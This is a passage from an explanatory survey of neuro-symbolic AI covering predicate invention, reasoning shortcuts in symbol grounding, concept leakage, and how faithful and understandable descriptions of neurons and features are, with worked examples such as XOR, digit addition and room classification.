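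For a new word, a neural network uses the examples and the relations to known concepts to propose several boxes, and FALCON keeps the one that best covers the example objects. This rule alone would favour very large boxes, so the network has to learn sensible sizes from questions about other images. Mei and colleagues report that FALCON learned new concepts more accurately than earlier methods for fast concept learning, on both synthetic and natural images, though it can learn only the words that someone chooses to teach it.

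### Inventing predicates

Predicate invention instead lets a system build new predicates from the ones it has. *Neural-Symbolic Predicate Invention* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2023) brought this older idea from inductive logic programming to systems that learn rules from visual scenes. *EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024), a later system for games, starts from recordings of a trained neural player and looks for rules that explain the player's actions.

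People supply only two functions, which measure the distance and the direction between two objects. EXPIL divides their values into ranges and makes each range a candidate predicate. For distances up to 100, this could give `Distance_[0,1)`, `Distance_[1,2)` and so on up to `Distance_[99,100)`. Most of these are useless, so EXPIL scores each predicate p for an action such as jumping:

    necessity(p) = average truth degree of p over the states in which the player jumped

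Suppose the player jumped in four recorded states, where "the enemy is at a distance between 0 and 1" has truth degrees of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2. The predicate's necessity is then 0.7. If the player jumps only when an enemy is near, the same predicate for distances between 99 and 100 would have a necessity close to 0.

A fact that is true in every state would score 1, even though it doesn't help decide when to jump. EXPIL therefore also evaluates its rules on states in which the player did something else, and it adjusts their weights by playing the game. It can then join several rules into a new predicate. In one example, three rules cover enemy distances of 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. The new predicate is true if any of them applies, so it is true when the enemy is less than 3 units away, which is a usable definition of "close". Shindo and colleagues, by contrast, had to train αILP's `closeby`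 predicate separately. Nobody has to name EXPIL's new predicate in advance, but a reader has to work out its meaning from the three rules.

Sha and colleagues report that EXPIL outperformed both neural players and earlier logic-based ones in games that require logical reasoning, while needing less background knowledge. It received the objects and their positions directly, so the result doesn't show that predicate invention works with errors in perception. EXPIL also builds every new predicate from distances and directions, so it can't invent one for colour. IVNTR avoids this limit by training a new network for each predicate, but the definition is then a set of weights, which people can't read as they can EXPIL's rules. *VisualPredicator* describes a robot-planning language that combines neural and symbolic elements, and an algorithm that invents predicates in that language. It tests this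 approach in five simulated robot environments.

### Discovering concepts without labels

*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) describes NCB, a system that builds its vocabulary from images without labels, questions or captions. A neural network first learns to compress each image and reconstruct it. The compressed form has a slot for each object, and each slot is divided into blocks for different properties, such as colour or shape, which are not assigned to blocks in advance.

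A clustering algorithm then groups similar values within each block, and each group becomes a concept. NCB gives these concepts codes instead of names, so the third concept of block A is A3. To describe a new object, NCB compares each of the object's blocks with stored examples and takes the code of the closest one. The result is a list of discrete symbols that a logic program can use, much like Pix2Code's object lists.

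To find out what A3 means, a person can look at examples of it or ask how it differs from A5. NCB can also replace the relevant block of an object with the one for A3 and generate the changed image. If the only change is that the object turns purple, A3 probably means purple. The groups don't always match human concepts, though. For example, NCB may find two groups for purple, which a person can merge by giving both the same code.

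In the reported experiments, NCB's concepts worked about as well as those from supervised models in later reasoning tasks, including CLEVR-Sudoku, a new set of visual puzzles that require both perception and reasoning. NCB discovers only properties of single objects, so the language that uses its codes still has to supply "all", numbers and relations.

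## Do the symbols mean what their names say?

The codes in Neural Concept Binder get their meanings only after training. More often, somebody first writes a rule that contains words such as `pedestrian`, and a network then learns when each word applies. If the network trains only on final answers, only the rule ties its use of a word to the word's ordinary meaning, and the rule may not be enough.

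Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an introduction to this problem, use the example of a car with a simple rule:

    stop ⇔ pedestrian or red_light

Suppose the network reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, and a pedestrian whenever it sees a red light. The car still stops exactly when it should, so no one could detect the error from its final answers. But when it stops for a pedestrian, it gives a red light as the reason. The error becomes dangerous if an engineer reuses the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would then drive on with pedestrians in the road.

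### Reasoning shortcuts and the XOR example

The car's confusion of pedestrians with red lights is a reasoning shortcut. To define the term formally, let g be the true values of the concepts in an input and α(g) the values that the network reports. The rule β turns concept values into a label. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if

    α(g) ≠ g           for at least one g
    β(α(g)) = β(g)     for every g in the training data

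and if the system could learn a network that behaves like α. (In the full definition, α(g) is a probability distribution. The version here covers networks that always report the same values for the same true concepts.)

The smallest example uses two bits and their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. A network that reads both bits inverted gives these results:

| True bits | Reported bits | Correct label | Label from reported bits |
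|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network gets every label right and every bit wrong. More data can't help, because there are no other cases.

The number of such shortcuts is the number of maps α that keep every training label correct, minus one for the intended map. For XOR, two pairs of bits have the label 0 and two have the label 1. A network that processes both bits together can map each true pair to either of the two pairs with the same label. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 maps, of which 15 are wrong. A network that processes each bit separately can only keep a bit, invert it or replace it with a constant. The labels stay correct only if it keeps both bits or inverts both, so only one wrong map remains.

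In general, M combinations of concepts with the same label multiply the number of maps by M^M. For example, the driving task could have a third concept, a green light, with the car allowed to go only if the light is green and there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian. Seven of the eight combinations would then mean "stop". A network that reads the whole scene at once would have 7^7 = 823,543 maps that give the right answers, only one of which is intended. This count doesn't measure how likely training is to end at a wrong map.

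### Digit addition

In digit addition, the number of shortcuts depends heavily on the training examples. Marconato and colleagues consider a training set with only two pairs of handwritten digits. One pair is a 4 and a 5, with the label 9, and the other is a 3 and a 2, with the label 5. The same network reads each digit separately.

The network can read the 4 as any digit from 0 to 9, as long as it reads the 5 as the digit that brings the sum to 9, which gives ten possibilities. There are six possibilities for the 3 and the 2, which must sum to 5, so 60 groundings fit the data and 59 of them are wrong. For example, the network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

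Extra labels or extra examples reduce the number:

| Training signal | Groundings that fit | Wrong groundings |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of the two pairs | 60 | 59 |
| Sums, and whether the first digit is greater | 15 | 14 |
| Sums and products | 4 | 3 |
| Sums, products and the comparison | 1 | 0 |
| Sums, with the extra example 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Sums, with 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

Sums and products together are not quite enough to leave only the intended grounding, although Marconato and colleagues state that they are. A network that swaps 4 and 5 changes neither the sum nor the product, and the same goes for 2 and 3. The comparison is needed to tell 4 from 5 and 2 from 3.

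The example 5 + 5 = 10 is useful because it has only one unknown. If the training set pairs every digit with itself, the sums determine all ten digits. Full digit addition therefore has no shortcuts for a network that reads one digit at a time, which helps explain how NeurASP's network could learn single digits from sums alone. Pairing each bit with itself doesn't determine the bits for XOR, since 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0. If a network reads both digits together, addition has shortcuts even when the training set includes every pair. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9, and the network could report each of them as any of the ten, so there are 10^10 ways to label those pairs that all give the correct sum.

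In the driving example, more data doesn't help either, because the rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike, but adding another rule does. If the system also requires that red and green lights never appear together, a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights breaks this rule whenever somebody stands in front of a green light. The same fix doesn't work for addition, because its rules can't sensibly be edited.

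Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, present an answer set program that checks before training whether a rule and its examples allow only the intended grounding. In one of their cases, the network reads the digits 0 to 3 and knows only that 0 and 3 add up to 3 and that 1 and 2 do too. If no two digits share a reading, eight groundings fit. Telling the network which digit is the 1 leaves two, since 0 and 3 can still trade places. (The paper gives four, which is the number if digits may share a reading.)

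Takemura and colleagues prove that checking whether any two symbols can be swapped is not enough to establish what the symbols mean. For example, take the symbols 0, 1 and 2 and a rule stating only that 1 comes after 0, 2 after 1, and 0 after 2. Swapping any two symbols breaks the rule, but reading 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and 2 as 0 does not. Takemura and colleagues also prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

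A rule that only constrains the network's outputs can fail in a simpler way. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy "P implies Q" by always predicting that P is false. For example, a network that never reports a bicycle satisfies the rule that every bicycle has wheels without learning what a wheel is.

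### Shortcuts in trained networks

Experiments confirm that the problem these counts make possible does occur. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested DeepProbLog, which joins neural networks to a probabilistic logic program, on tasks from a benchmark built to study shortcuts. Its F1 score for recognising the concepts was 4 percent on a digit task and 25 percent on a task with Kandinsky patterns. Guessing among ten equally common digits would score about 10 percent, so the network was worse than guessing at recognising the digits its rule refers to.

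*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compares two ways of supplying symbols to the same fixed program, training a network through the program and prompting a large pretrained model, Gemini. On the Leaf dataset, the trained network gave more correct final answers. But in the cases that only the trained network got right, its symbols were mostly no better than Gemini's. They were wrong but happened to lead to the right answer. Choosing between the two systems by final accuracy alone would therefore favor the one with less trustworthy explanations.

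Shortcuts may do no harm within one task. Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which a player must collect a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door. The player can collect them in either order, so the network can swap their names and the player still learns to win. The swap matters only in a new task that treats the two differently. Researchers who counted the possible shortcuts for the formulas that commonly define such tasks found an extremely high number.

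### Remedies and their costs

The overview by Marconato and colleagues records whether each remedy removed all shortcuts in published tests:

| Remedy | Extra labels | Digit addition | Kandinsky patterns | CLEVR | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| One or a few labelled examples per concept | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Several tasks at once | yes | yes | untested | untested | untested |
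| Reconstruction | no | yes | untested | untested | untested |
| Separate reading of objects | no | untested | no | untested | untested |

Training the network on concept labels is the most direct way to make the symbols mean what their names say. Labels are expensive, and in the worst case people have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the concepts wrong in the rest. Pretrained models could supply labels cheaply, but they misidentify even some basic concepts.

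Andolfi and Giunchiglia needed far fewer labels. Their network turns each image into a vector and compares it with each concept's prototype, the average vector of that concept's labelled examples. The closer the image is to a prototype, the more probable that concept becomes. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's F1 score for concepts rose from 4 to 96 percent on the digit task and from 25 to 94 percent on the Kandinsky task.

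One example has such a large effect because it influences how the network learns from unlabelled images. Andolfi and Giunchiglia calculate the size of the training signal for an image of a dog and a rule about which animals are mammals, birds and fish. The image's vector lies closest to the prototype for "dog", and the signal is about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and almost nothing for "shark". In an ordinary network it is about 1.0 for all four, so resemblance to the labelled dog has no influence.

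The method assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster, which is more plausible for digits than for street scenes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report significant improvements on driving scenes, but the table shows that shortcuts remained there. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) objects that someone has to derive a new training objective by hand for each task.

Training on several tasks at once requires labels for every task, and it's hard to know in advance which tasks will help. In the small addition example, adding the comparison as a second task left 14 wrong groundings and adding the product left three, although both look like reasonable choices.

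Reconstruction needs no labels. A second network is trained to redraw the input from the reported concepts, which is impossible if the first network reads both a 2 and a 5 as 4. This rules out groundings that merge concepts but not those that rename them. In the small addition example, 36 of the 60 groundings give the four digits four different readings. Only one of these is correct, so 35 wrong ones would remain. The "yes" for reconstruction in the table therefore can't hold for every version of digit addition. The second network also adds to the computation needed for training, and redrawing a street scene from a few concepts is hardly possible.

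Reading objects separately takes little effort when two digits are in separate images, and it cuts the shortcuts for XOR from 15 to one. In a photograph, the system first has to find the objects, and errors in finding them add noise to every later step. The table also shows that separation alone did not remove all shortcuts on Kandinsky patterns. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) combines object-by-object perception with a limited number of concept labels. It still reports difficulty with rules that combine many concepts, because the network has to get all of them right at once.

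*Logic of Hypotheses* names the concepts after training, which takes less work. This is enough if the network has only mixed up which symbol stands for which concept, but renaming can't separate two concepts that the network has merged.

### Reporting uncertainty instead

If some shortcuts remain, the network's probabilities could at least show which concepts are doubtful. Marconato and colleagues explain why most of these systems can't do this properly. Suppose the input shows the bits 1 and 0, and the label is their XOR, which is 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit the label, so a network that expressed this uncertainty would give each pair a probability of 0.5. But many systems predict the two bits independently. If each bit has a probability of 0.5 of being 1, all four pairs have a probability of 0.25, so half of the total probability is on (0, 0) and (1, 1), which give the wrong label. Such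 a system can predict the label with certainty only by giving one of the correct pairs a probability of 1.

A method called bears gets around this by training several networks and rewarding them for finding different groundings. In the driving example, one network might label pedestrians as red lights while another does the opposite. Averaging their predictions gives an uncertain result for these two concepts but a confident one for the green light, because the networks agree on it. Five to ten networks are enough in practice, so training takes several times as much computation as usual. NeSyDM, a later method, trains a single model that can represent dependencies between concepts. In the reported tests, its uncertainty was at least as well calibrated as that of bears.

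Both methods show which concepts to distrust and which to label first, but neither removes a shortcut. Choosing what to label this way has worked better than relying on the uncertainty of ordinary systems. Agreement between the networks does not prove that a grounding is correct, because they may all have learned the same wrong one.

### Concept leakage

A symbol can predict its concept accurately and still carry information that its name doesn't describe. This problem, called concept leakage, affects concept bottleneck models, which predict a score for each concept and then compute the label from those scores alone.

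Suppose such a model has to tell crows from ravens and its only concept is "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so a yes-or-no answer could not separate them. But the network could learn to output 0.9 for crows and 0.7 for ravens. Both scores are above 0.5, so the model labels the wings correctly every time, and the last layer can separate the species with a cut-off at 0.8. A reader would conclude that the model recognises crows by their black wings, when the score actually encodes the network's prediction of the species.

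Concept accuracy exposes a reasoning shortcut but not this leak, because it is 100 percent here. Rounding the scores exposes the leak. If every score above 0.5 becomes 1, the last layer receives the same input for both species, and with equal numbers of crows and ravens, its accuracy in classifying the species falls to 50 percent.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* notes that bottleneck models remain prone to leakage when concept labels are scarce. The Deep Concept Reasoner might have a similar problem even with rounded scores, because the vectors it uses to choose each rule could contain information about the label. Systems that apply one fixed rule to true-or-false values don't have this problem.

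### Do pretrained models avoid the problem?

The systems above learn their concepts from the rule, whereas Vision-Language Programs relies on a model that learned its words beforehand. Marconato and colleagues expect this to help. Training a model to match huge numbers of images with captions in effect gives it many concept labels and has it solve many tasks at once, which are two of the more effective remedies.

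That doesn't guarantee correct symbols. If a vision-language model often labels sparklers as candles, and only the positive images contain sparklers, the search will find that "there are candles" fits all the examples. The program then classifies the images correctly for the wrong reason. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, except that the error comes from the pretrained model and not from training through the rule. Marconato and colleagues consider it an open question whether pretrained models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, because the current theory doesn't cover models without a fixed rule.

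### Correct symbols in the wrong rule

Some systems learn the rule as well as the concepts, and errors in the two can cancel out. In the XOR task, a network could invert only the first bit while the system learns the rule "the bits are equal" instead of "the bits differ", and every label would still be right. Marconato and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut. Renaming the first bit's values makes this shortcut harmless, but renaming doesn't fix others, and joint shortcuts can far outnumber ordinary ones. Concept labels don't solve the problem, because a system can recognise every concept correctly and still learn the wrong rule.

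Pix2Code's program for "more than two blue objects" is an example, since the intended concept also required a fourth object of any kind. With its inner variables filled in, the program that Wüst and colleagues report comes to this:

    (λ (x) (gt? (count (map (λ (z) (index color z)) x) blue) 2))

The program uses "blue" correctly but never checks for a fourth object:

| Scene | Intended concept | Program |
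|---|---|---|
| Two blue objects and two red ones | false | false |
| Three blue objects and a red one | true | true |
| Four blue objects | true | true |
| Three blue objects and nothing else | false | true |

The two differ only in the last case. One negative image of that kind would have ruled the program out, just as the example 5 + 5 = 10 rules out most of the wrong ways to read the digits.

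This error is much easier to find than a wrong grounding. Anyone who knows the intended concept can read the program, or GPT-4's translation of it ("There are more than two objects that are blue in color"), and notice that the fourth object is missing. But in the driving example, the rule looks the same whether or not the network confuses pedestrians with red lights.

A missing counterexample can also result in a program that tests the wrong attribute. In another test of Pix2Code, the intended concept was "all objects are metal and there exists one cube", but every object in the example images was cyan. Accuracy was low on test scenes with other colours, and rose to 100 percent after the researchers removed the colour functions from the library. They could do this because they knew that colour was irrelevant, but the change also prevents the system from learning any concept that involves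 colour.

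## Does the description match what the network computes?

Unlike a wrong Pix2Code program, a wrong description of a trained network doesn't affect any answers, so someone has to check it against the network. The usual measure is fidelity, the rate at which the two agree.

### What a single fidelity figure can hide

Suppose someone extracts a program from a network that tells bathrooms from bedrooms, and tests the program on 950 photographs of ordinary rooms and 50 of hotel rooms with a tub beside the bed.

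| Photographs | Number | Program and network agree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rooms | 950 | 950 | 100% |
| Hotel rooms with a tub | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 960 | 96% |

The program is wrong about the network on four out of five photographs of hotel rooms, although a reader who sees only the 96 percent would expect one error in 25 photographs.

Extraction methods make this pattern likely. NeSyFOLD, for example, sets a minimum number of training images per rule, so it can omit the exception for hotel rooms if the training set has only a few images of them.

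The overall figure also depends on the mix of test images. If r is the share of hotel rooms and nothing else changes, then

    fidelity = (1 − r) × 1 + r × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8r

The same program and network would have a fidelity of 60 percent on a travel website where half the photographs show such rooms. Test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so a published figure holds only for that collection's mix of images. Measuring fidelity separately for each group of images would help, but someone has to know which groups matter, and estimates for rare groups are imprecise. If the program and network agree on 10 of 50 photographs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percent.

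### Different programs with the same fidelity

A second program might also agree with the network on 960 photographs, but have all 40 of its disagreements among the ordinary rooms. Because there are only two labels, the two programs would then contradict each other on 80 photographs. They would still have the same fidelity, so we couldn't use it to choose between them.

Two programs can even agree on every test image and still explain the network differently. Suppose the network has one kernel for tubs and another for white tiles, and that in every test photograph either both are active or neither is. These two rules then have exactly the same fidelity:

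    target(X, 'bathroom') :- bathtub(X).
    target(X, 'bathroom') :- white_tiles(X).

Switching off the tub kernel would change the network's answer according to the first, but not according to the second. Choosing between them requires finding photographs with only one of the two things or changing one of the kernels directly.

Boggust and colleagues point out that many valid semantic regexes can describe the same feature, much as programmers can write the same function in many ways. If two expressions match all the same texts, the choice between them is a matter of style. The tub and tile rules, however, are known to agree only on the photographs tested so far.

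Testing an explanation by changing the network directly doesn't always rule out the alternatives either. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports experiments on questions that a language model has to answer in steps. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with those from the first-step question usually changed the answer in the expected way, while doing the same to random neurons never did. But a few of the 12 were usually enough, and in many cases two groups with no neuron in common each changed the answer. An explanation that named either group alone would therefore pass the test. The experiments concern sets of neurons, but extracted programs could well have the same problem.

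### Three tests for the description of a unit

A whole program has outputs to compare with the network's. The description of a single unit needs other tests, and there are three that researchers sometimes run together:

| Question | Procedure | A description that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does it pick out the inputs that activate the unit? | Take existing inputs and compare those that fit the description with those that activate the unit | "Wednesday", for a unit that responds to every day of the week |
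| Do inputs made from it activate the unit? | Write or draw new inputs that fit the description and measure the unit's response | "belt", for a unit that responds only to the phrase "under someone's belt" |
| Does changing the unit change the output as described? | Switch the unit off or force it to a high value and look at what the network produces | "business competition", for a unit that makes a language model write about war |

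*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) turned these questions into the scores that Boggust and colleagues later used for semantic regexes. The first two scores compare texts that fit the description with texts that don't. Suppose two fitting texts activate the feature at 3.5 and 5, and four other texts activate it at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Pairing each fitting text with each of the four others gives 8 pairs. The fitting text has the higher activation in 7 of them, a share s of 0.875. The score is |2s − 1|, here 0.75. An unrelated description would have s near 0.5 and a score near zero.

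The "belt" example comes from their results. Nearly all the real passages that activate that feature contain the word "belt", so the description does well on existing text. But a model asked to write about belts mostly produces sentences about clothing, which leave the feature inactive.

For the third test, they force the feature to several strengths and have a language model judge how often the continuations express the concept. If R₀ is the share with the feature switched off and R_max is the highest share at any strength, then

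    faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

with zero as the lowest possible value. If the concept appears in 10 percent of texts with the feature off and in 55 percent at the best strength, the score is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5.

A good score on one measure is weak evidence of good scores on the others. Puri and colleagues took descriptions of neurons in a Llama model and selected the top tenth by an older measure, which checks how well a language model can predict activations from the description. These descriptions were barely better than average on the first two questions and worse than average on purity, which falls when unrelated texts also activate the neuron strongly.

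Formal descriptions have an advantage in the first test when a computer can check them directly. Prose and the fields of semantic regexes need a judge, and the judge makes mistakes. Puri and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini gave the same rating as the larger GPT-4o for 93 percent of the texts that GPT-4o rated as showing no trace of the concept, but for only 79 percent of those it rated as showing the concept clearly.

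### Early prose descriptions of neurons

Bills and colleagues (2023) published GPT-4's descriptions of 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, each with a score for how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from the description. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

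They treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. To check the first half, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each into a sentence. On average, 64 percent activated the neuron. To check the second half, they searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron, and only 50 percent of it fitted the description. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

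The scores from GPT-4 had missed all this, and Huang and colleagues explain why with a small calculation. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The error can show up only if one of the random five contains "2001". If a share p of all passages contains it, the chance of that is

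    1 − (1 − p)^5

For one passage in 1,000, this is about 0.5 percent. A description that is wrong about half of what it covers would therefore almost always get a perfect score, for the same reason that 50 hotel rooms barely affect a fidelity of 96 percent.

The researchers used interventions to test whether the model uses a neuron for the concept in the neuron's description. For example, given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. They then rerun the prompt, but give the neurons under test the values they have when the prompt contains 2000 instead. If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, it must be getting the year from somewhere else.

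They ran tests of this kind on numbers, verbs, locations and expressions of time. Choosing neurons by their GPT-4 descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of neurons by that measure accounted for 80 percent of the effect.

The poor result is partly due to the neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, so even a perfect description of one neuron might fail this test. But simple correlation did better, which shows that useful groups of neurons existed and that the descriptions didn't help to find them. The network and the methods are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current descriptions. Huang and colleagues concluded that structured languages, such as programming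 languages, were a more promising medium than prose, though they didn't test one.

### Testing names with generated images

Image networks allow a very direct form of the second test. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) gave a neuron's description to a text-to-image model, generated 50 images and measured how strongly they activated the neuron. They compared these images with ordinary control images. The score is the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more than the control image, so chance level is 0.5.

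They first checked the procedure on output neurons, whose correct names are the class labels. The correct names scored 0.98 or 0.99 on four networks, and random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The images are therefore realistic enough for the procedure to distinguish correct names from incorrect ones, at least for ordinary objects.

The CoSy study compared three naming methods on 50 neurons from a late layer in each of six networks. MILAN, which writes free phrases, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, not far from guessing. CLIP-Dissect, which picks words from a long list, averaged between 0.78 and 0.95, and INVERT, which uses the labels of an image collection, averaged between 0.73 and 0.96. MILAN often produced phrases like "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard to draw, so some of its low scores may come from the image generator. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses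 names by the same measure that CoSy uses for scoring.

INVERT can also join labels with logical operators, but Kopf and colleagues limited it to one label per neuron. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether longer formulas describe neurons better than single words.

Testing a formula properly would take more than one set of images. For "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", generated pictures of brown rivers could confirm that the neuron responds to water that isn't blue. Testing the exception would also require pictures of blue rivers, to check that the neuron stays inactive. The procedure can also give a high score to a name that is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all dogs, pictures generated from "dalmatian" would score close to 1.

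### Describing a feature by its effect

Descriptions based on activating inputs leave out how the unit affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example used in the last row of the table above. One feature is active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, these facts suggest a feature for expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact shows alone.

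The descriptions were written in three ways. The first, which is the usual one, shows an explainer model the passages that activate the feature most. The second multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the language model uses to score its next word, and shows the explainer the words with the highest and lowest scores. The third forces the feature to a high value on a few random texts and lists the words whose scores change most.

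For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and a description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers had the model continue phrases such as "I think" with the feature forced to a high value, and did the same for two random features. A judge then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

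The input-based descriptions did best on the input test and worst on the output test. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, 86 percent of them passed the input test, compared with 71 and 74 percent for the other two methods. On the output test, for sparse autoencoder features from the main information stream of Gemma-2-2B, the judge picked the right texts for 49 percent of the input-based descriptions and for 57 and 55 percent of the others. In Gemma, combining the methods improved on the best single one by 6 to 10 percent on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output scores are noisy, and a vague description may be enough for the judge to rule out two random alternatives.

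The output-based descriptions also helped find inputs for "dead" features, which had seemed never to activate. Prompts built from these descriptions, often just a start marker and one word, activated 62 percent of the dead features tried in the main stream, but only 9 percent of those in the feed-forward layers. The first test can therefore miss a feature entirely if the collection of texts contains none that activate it.

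Later work uses both ideas. *SAEExplainer* (2026) evaluates feature descriptions with the same two tests. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives a vision-language model an empty image, sets one visual feature to a high value and asks the model what it sees. Both produce descriptions in ordinary prose.

### Interventions on formal descriptions

Comparable tests of logical or structured descriptions are hard to find as of 2026. In one from 2025, semantic regexes had lower faithfulness than prose descriptions based on twenty passages on all three collections of features. For the smaller Gemma collection, the mean was 0.38 and the standard deviation was 0.45. The largest standard deviation possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean is about 0.49, so most features must have scored close to 0 or 1.

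A correct expression can still score near 0. `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes what activates a feature. The feature might make the model write about evening events without making it write "p.m.", and the judge would count the description as a failure. To pass all three tests, a structured language would need one expression for what activates the feature and another for the feature's effect.

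The Python programs that Hayes and colleagues substitute for attention heads face a stricter test, because the network has to work with the weights the programs compute. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) comes closest to testing rules this way with its method, MechaRule. A language model generates predicates for a particular task, and a rule learner combines them into candidate rules. MechaRule then switches off groups of neurons, narrows the search to those that matter, and attaches a predicate to neurons only if the interventions support it. The resulting evidence may not carry over to other tasks.

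According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), switching a feature off can show that a behaviour depends on it under the tested conditions, and forcing it to a high value can show that it is enough to produce the behaviour in some context. Neither test identifies the operation that the feature performs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) adds that the rest of the network reacts to the change. After researchers remove an attention head, later parts can partly compensate, so a small effect may understate the head's normal role. Interventions can also overstate a part's role. In the paper's example, suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover, which suggests that the sudden change also upset other regions.

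### Letting the program make the decision

People who extract rules can respond to most of these doubts by replacing the network's final layers with the rules. NeSyFOLD does this, and Sawant and Krejčí describe it as a decision-making model with a readable justification for every answer.

The rules fully determine how the new model gets from its predicates to its label. If they give "bathroom" for a tub without a bed and "bedroom" otherwise, setting `bed` to true is certain to change "bathroom" to "bedroom". In the original network, the final layers weigh the bed kernel's response against those of hundreds of other kernels, so raising that response might not change the label. Raising it and checking the label would directly test whether the rules describe the original network.

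The reply therefore concerns a different model. In the example with 1,000 photographs, replacing the final layers changes the answer for 40 of the 50 hotel rooms. Some of the new answers may be better, but the model needs to be tested again on those rooms. How many answers change also depends on the task, since NeSyFOLD's rules agreed with the network far less often on ten kinds of room than on two.

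The rules that replace a network also don't explain decisions the network has already made, such as refusing a loan. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) mention in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* that somebody may have to explain a model after the fact in legal proceedings.

A program that reproduces every label may still not describe how the network computes them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes functional substitution, where a replacement preserves the model's behaviour, from mechanistic faithfulness, where an explanation also predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to. The tub and tile rules could both preserve the network's behaviour on the photographs above, but at most one could also predict the effects of such changes.

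Another option is to train a network designed to be read as a formula. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes such networks, which are named after a logic with degrees of truth. If all the neurons meet a certain condition, the formula matches the network exactly. Otherwise, the method measures how far the two differ. The paper calls the gap between an ordinary network and the rules extracted from it irreducible, which is too strong in general. A network with three yes-or-no inputs has only eight possible inputs, so a list of eight rules can match it perfectly, although no one could list every possible input for a network that takes photographs.

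A replacement program also leaves the computation that produces its predicates unchanged. Madsen and colleagues point out that when a system turns a question into a small program such as `find-max-num(filter(find()))`, a reader can follow the program, but the process that produced it may still be opaque. In NeSyFOLD with VGG16, the thirteen convolutional layers still turn the pixels into the bits that the rules use. If the `bathtub` kernel responds to white tiles instead, the justification will list the correct bits but refer to a bathtub that may not be in the photograph.

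## Can people understand the descriptions and act on them?

A justification that mentions a bathtub when the kernel has responded to tiles will mislead readers. A description that is right about the network can also be useless, because readers may misapply it or may already have worked out the same thing from a few examples. Fidelity measures only how well a description matches the network, so finding these problems requires testing descriptions with people.

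### Michie's criterion

In 1988, Donald Michie argued that learning systems should be judged by what people can do with their output as well as by their predictions. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes his three criteria. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data, and the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then does better than someone who has studied only the training data.

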